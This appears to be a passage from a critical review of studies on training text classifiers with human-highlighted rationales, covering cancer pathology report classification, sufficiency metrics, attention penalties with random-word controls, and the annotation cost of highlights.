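| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| with 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| with 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

With the plain classifier, the rationales led to about 70 more correct labels on the test set, and the additional reports to about 400. With phrase attention, the rationales led to about 90 more and the additional reports to about 180. Metzner and colleagues call the rise in macro-F1 from 0.597 to 0.617 significant, but they computed the margin of error as if macro-F1 were a share of 22,012 reports. Macro-F1 is an average over sites, and four sites have only about three test reports each. Labeling one more report from such a site correctly can raise macro-F1 by 0.007, as much as the margin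 of error.

The comparison may favor the additional reports. Metzner and colleagues chose them at random, apart from matching the mix of cancer sites. If they came from the same pool as the test reports, they resembled the test set more than the corrected reports did, which could explain some of their advantage. The experiment also lacks a control with random 14-word excerpts, which would show whether the small gain from rationales depends on which words the specialists chose.

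Before settling on extra texts, Metzner and colleagues tried two ways of using the rationales inside the network. The plain classifier's macro-F1 was 0.547. Training it to predict which words belonged to a rationale lowered this to 0.525, while adding an attention layer restricted to the rationale words raised it to 0.573, more than the 0.562 from extra texts. But the phrase-attention layer reached 0.582 without any rationales, so the gain may have come from the additional layer, and they did not test the restricted layer without the restriction.

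### Rationales for only ten cancer sites

Metzner and colleagues also simulated a low-resource setting by adding only 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites. The classifier still trained on all 87,252 reports, so the experiment does not test the small training sets where highlights helped film and restaurant review classifiers. The F1 scores below are for the plain classifier, then for the one with phrase attention.

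| Site (training reports) | No rationales | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (25,160) | 0.982 / 0.984 | 0.980 / 0.986 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.982 / 0.987 |
| Prostate (1,847) | 0.816 / 0.868 | 0.829 / 0.864 | 0.845 / 0.841 | 0.836 / 0.871 |
| Stomach (1,612) | 0.789 / 0.813 | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.781 / 0.804 | 0.766 / 0.795 |
| Thyroid (1,500) | 0 / 0.307 | 0.226 / 0.180 | 0.222 / 0.313 | 0.089 / 0.152 |
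| Kidney (1,068) | 0.521 / 0.511 | 0.522 / 0.477 | 0.554 / 0.503 | 0.432 / 0.521 |
| Macro-F1, all sites | 0.567 / 0.597 | 0.555 / 0.583 | 0.568 / 0.589 | 0.570 / 0.590 |

The changes follow no consistent pattern. With phrase attention, macro-F1 was lower than without rationales at every size. Metzner and colleagues suggest that short phrases differ so much from full reports that a few of them act as noise. The classifier may also have learned that a very short text belongs to one of the ten sites, which doesn't help it classify full reports.

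The thyroid scores suggest a problem with the reports themselves. Without rationales, the plain classifier recognized none of the 529 thyroid reports in the test set, although it had trained on 1,500. It scored 0.816 on prostate reports after training on only slightly more of them. Since the training reports are mostly corrected errors, the thyroid reports among them may differ from ordinary ones.

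### Training without the highlighted words

To see how much the classifier depends on the highlighted words, Metzner and colleagues trained one version on rationales alone and another on reports with the rationales deleted, then tested both on full reports.

| Training texts | Plain: accuracy | Plain: macro-F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
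| Reports without the rationale | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |

Phrases averaging 14 words were enough for the classifier to label about four in five full reports correctly, so the specialists chose informative text. But deleting these phrases from the training reports barely lowered accuracy, because a report usually contains other evidence for the site and the classifier learned from that. Macro-F1 fell more, which suggests that the phrases matter more for rare sites. Rationales add little as extra texts partly because they repeat words from reports the classifier already has, while a new report adds new wording.

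### Attention with rationales and with more reports

Metzner and colleagues compared the words highlighted in the rationales for 2,446 test reports with the words that received the highest weights in the added attention layer. They used cut-offs at the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles, which keep the top 10%, 5% and 2% of words, or about 55, 27 and 11 words in a test report of average length (549 words). Random weights would put the same percentages of a rationale's words in these sets. Because the overlap depends on the cut-off, classifiers should only be compared at the same one. The training regimes ranked as follows.

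| Training texts | Overlap, word-level attention | Overlap, phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | lowest | lowest |
| Reports without the rationale | medium | medium |
| Full reports | medium | medium |
| Full reports and more reports | about as high as with rationales | medium |
| Full reports and rationales | highest | highest |

The classifier trained on rationales alone agreed least with the specialists, perhaps because its training texts were only a few words long and it never had to find the important phrase in a long report. The classifier trained on reports without their rationales agreed with the specialists about as well as the one trained on full reports, so a classifier can agree with people's highlights without being trained on them.

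The additional reports had labels but nothing marking which words matter, yet they raised word-level overlap about as much as rationales did. This fits the idea that attention had learned too little because data was scarce. With more reports, the classifier encounters the same site names and tumor terms in more contexts, with different incidental words around them. The result also means that a rise in overlap after training on rationales does not prove that the classifier learned from people's choices, since more training text of any kind might have the same effect.

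At phrase level, only the rationales clearly raised the overlap. This may be because a label does not show where an informative phrase starts and ends, whereas a rationale used as a separate text contains exactly that phrase. Metzner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Under every training regime, overlap was higher for reports that the classifier labelled correctly. Higher accuracy could explain only a small part of the rise in overlap from additional reports, since accuracy on the whole test set rose by less than a point. Metzner and colleagues did not test whether the classifier relied on the words it weighted heavily, so the overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

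### Can a rationale support the label by itself?

Metzner and colleagues wondered whether poor rationales were holding the classifier back, and used sufficiency to filter them. They subtract the drop in probability from 1 and count a rise as no drop:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, P(predicted site | report) − P(predicted site | rationale))

Here 1 is the best score. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp and colleagues use the drop itself, calculated for the correct label instead of the predicted one, so lower is better. The table applies both formulas to three invented breast cancer reports, with a classifier that chooses only between breast and lung.

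| Report | P(breast), full report | P(breast), rationale only | Metzner's sufficiency | Kamp's sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale is enough | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Rationale needs its context | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Context misleads the classifier | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.70 |

In the last report, the rationale points to the right site, but the rest of the text leads the classifier to wrongly predict lung. As a result, Kamp's formula rates this rationale the best of the three, and Metzner's rates it the worst. A filter based on the predicted site can therefore discard the rationales that would correct the classifier's errors.

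Filtering rationales helped inconsistently in the pathology study. A threshold of 0.2 removed about 2,500 rationales and raised the plain classifier's macro-F1 from 0.571 to 0.586. A stricter threshold of 0.817 removed almost 16,000 and gave 0.580. With phrase attention, the scores were 0.617 without filtering, 0.620 with the lower threshold and 0.610 with the stricter one.

Kamp and colleagues tested whether classifiers gain more from rationales on tasks where the rationale alone supports the label well, a property called sufficiency. Across six tasks, the correlation between sufficiency and gain was −0.49 for BERT, in the expected direction but far from significant with so few tasks (p = 0.33). For the other three models, it was weak or absent.

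Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected when they looked at individual examples. On one task, BERT with supervised attention correctly labelled 95% of the examples with the highest sufficiency values, but only 33% of those with the lowest. They conclude that sufficiency measures how a rationale interacts with the words around it, and rename it contextual impact.

But much of this pattern follows from the formula. With two labels, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means it is right. Sufficiency can fall below −0.5 only if the classifier is wrong. Kamp and colleagues observed both thresholds in their data. Because sufficiency partly depends on whether the classifier was already right, it is a poor guide to which rationales are worth training on.

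### Attention penalties and finding the highlighted words

Unlike in the pathology study, Kamp and colleagues used rationales as targets for an attention penalty on the last layer. They also trained the same models separately as token classifiers, which only predict which words belong to the rationale. The next table gives F1, from 0 to 1, for ordinary training and then for training with the penalty, averaged over three runs. ModernBERT is a newer relative of BERT, and GPT-Neo, like Pythia, processes text only from left to right.

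| Task | Training texts | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an argument? Same topics | 4,193 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
| Is it an argument? New topics | 4,000 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Stanford film reviews | 6,917 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| HateXplain, words any annotator marked | 15,379 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
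| HateXplain, words all annotators marked | 15,379 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 549,339 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.70 |

In the remaining eight task versions, the model decides whether a sentence contains, for example, a person's name, and the name is the rationale. Even with the complete evidence as the rationale, BERT gained at most 3%. Across all 56 combinations of model and task version, the confidence interval lies entirely above no change in 11 cases and entirely below it in 6. These intervals are rough because each combination was run only three times.

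BERT improved most at recognizing arguments about topics it hadn't trained on, probably because the penalty made it rely less on words tied to the training topics. The other three models did worse on the same task, so the benefit depends on both the model and the data.

Kamp and colleagues also conclude that it is better to keep every word that any annotator marked in the HateXplain posts than only the words all annotators marked, because the relative gains were larger. But the two versions have the same posts and labels, so ordinary training should give the same score on both. For ModernBERT, it gave 0.50 on the first version and 0.55 on the second. The larger relative gain was measured from the lower score, and the supervised classifiers ended up about equally good.

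Finding the highlighted words more accurately did not go with better labels either. On arguments about new topics, ModernBERT found them with a token F1 of 0.73 and BERT with only 0.61, yet the attention penalty improved BERT's labels and made ModernBERT's slightly worse.

### Penalties toward random words

Few of the studies so far trained attention on random words as a control. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, using BERT and DeBERTa on film reviews, hate speech and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something). For each training text, they chose as many random words as the annotators had marked, avoiding the marked words where possible. The attention penalties helped most with 100 or 200 training examples, and random words often helped about as much as human rationales.

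The researchers suspect that the penalty adds noise that keeps the classifier from memorizing its training data. To test this, they shuffled the training labels, so the classifier could fit them only by memorizing. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, while BERT with either penalty did not. Spreading attention over all the words did no better than ordinary training, which counts against the idea that highlights help merely by making attention more even.

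Human rationales had a clear advantage when the training data contained a misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered some of 500 film reviews, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. The table gives BERT's macro-F1 on unaltered reviews, then on reviews with the marks swapped.

| Reviews with the cue | Labels only | Penalty toward random words | Penalty toward rationales |
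|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.90 / 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.01 |

When 75% of the reviews contained the punctuation cue, rationales raised BERT's score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words hardly changed it. But BERT still failed on nearly all the reviews with swapped marks, so it had learned about sentiment words but still relied on the punctuation. The advantage of rationales over random words also depended on how the penalty measured distance, and with one of the five penalties there was no advantage. DeBERTa was less affected by the cue and scored 0.88 on unaltered reviews when trained with labels only.

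### When rationales helped and when reports were better

The results depend on how the rationales enter training, so the table keeps the methods apart.

| Use of rationales | Helped | Made little difference | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training texts (Metzner and colleagues) | Macro-F1 with phrase attention, when all available rationales were added | Accuracy of the plain classifier | Macro-F1 with phrase attention, when only ten sites had rationales |
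| Attention penalty (Kamp and colleagues) | BERT on arguments about new topics | Film reviews for three of the four models | Pythia on arguments about familiar topics |
| Attention penalty (Herrewijnen and colleagues) | BERT trained on reviews with a misleading cue | Compared with random words, often no advantage | DeBERTa with one type of penalty |

Metzner and colleagues recommend using annotators' time to label more reports if accuracy is the goal. They compare adding rationales with adding the same number of reports, but a rationale usually takes less time than a new label. In *Enriched Annotations for Tumor Attribute Classification from Pathology Reports*, Altieri, Park and colleagues (2020) found that highlighting a relevant line while labelling a report took 20% longer than labelling alone at a hospital in San Francisco. At that rate, 96,679 rationales take as long as about 19,000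 new labels, and Metzner and colleagues did not test the effect of adding that many reports.

Highlights helped Altieri and colleagues, who had only 32 to 186 training reports for each of two cancers. Their method first scores every line for relevance, using the highlighted lines as training data. It then predicts a property of the tumor, such as its grade, from at most five of the highest-scoring lines, weighted by their scores. In most comparisons, it needed half as many reports as earlier methods to do as well. Highlighting makes each report take 1.2 times as long to annotate, so using half as many reports reduces total annotation time by 40%.

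With 32 colon cancer reports, the method raised macro-F1 by 0.17 over earlier methods. On kidney cancer with 128 or more reports, an ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate. As with hard word selection, the part that makes the prediction receives only the selected lines.

The registries in the pathology study have a full collection of about 1.57 million reports with a recorded primary site. It includes 181 reports for the trachea, fewer than ten of which were in the training set. The registries could therefore add reports even for rare cancers without any new labelling, which a hospital with a few hundred reports cannot do.
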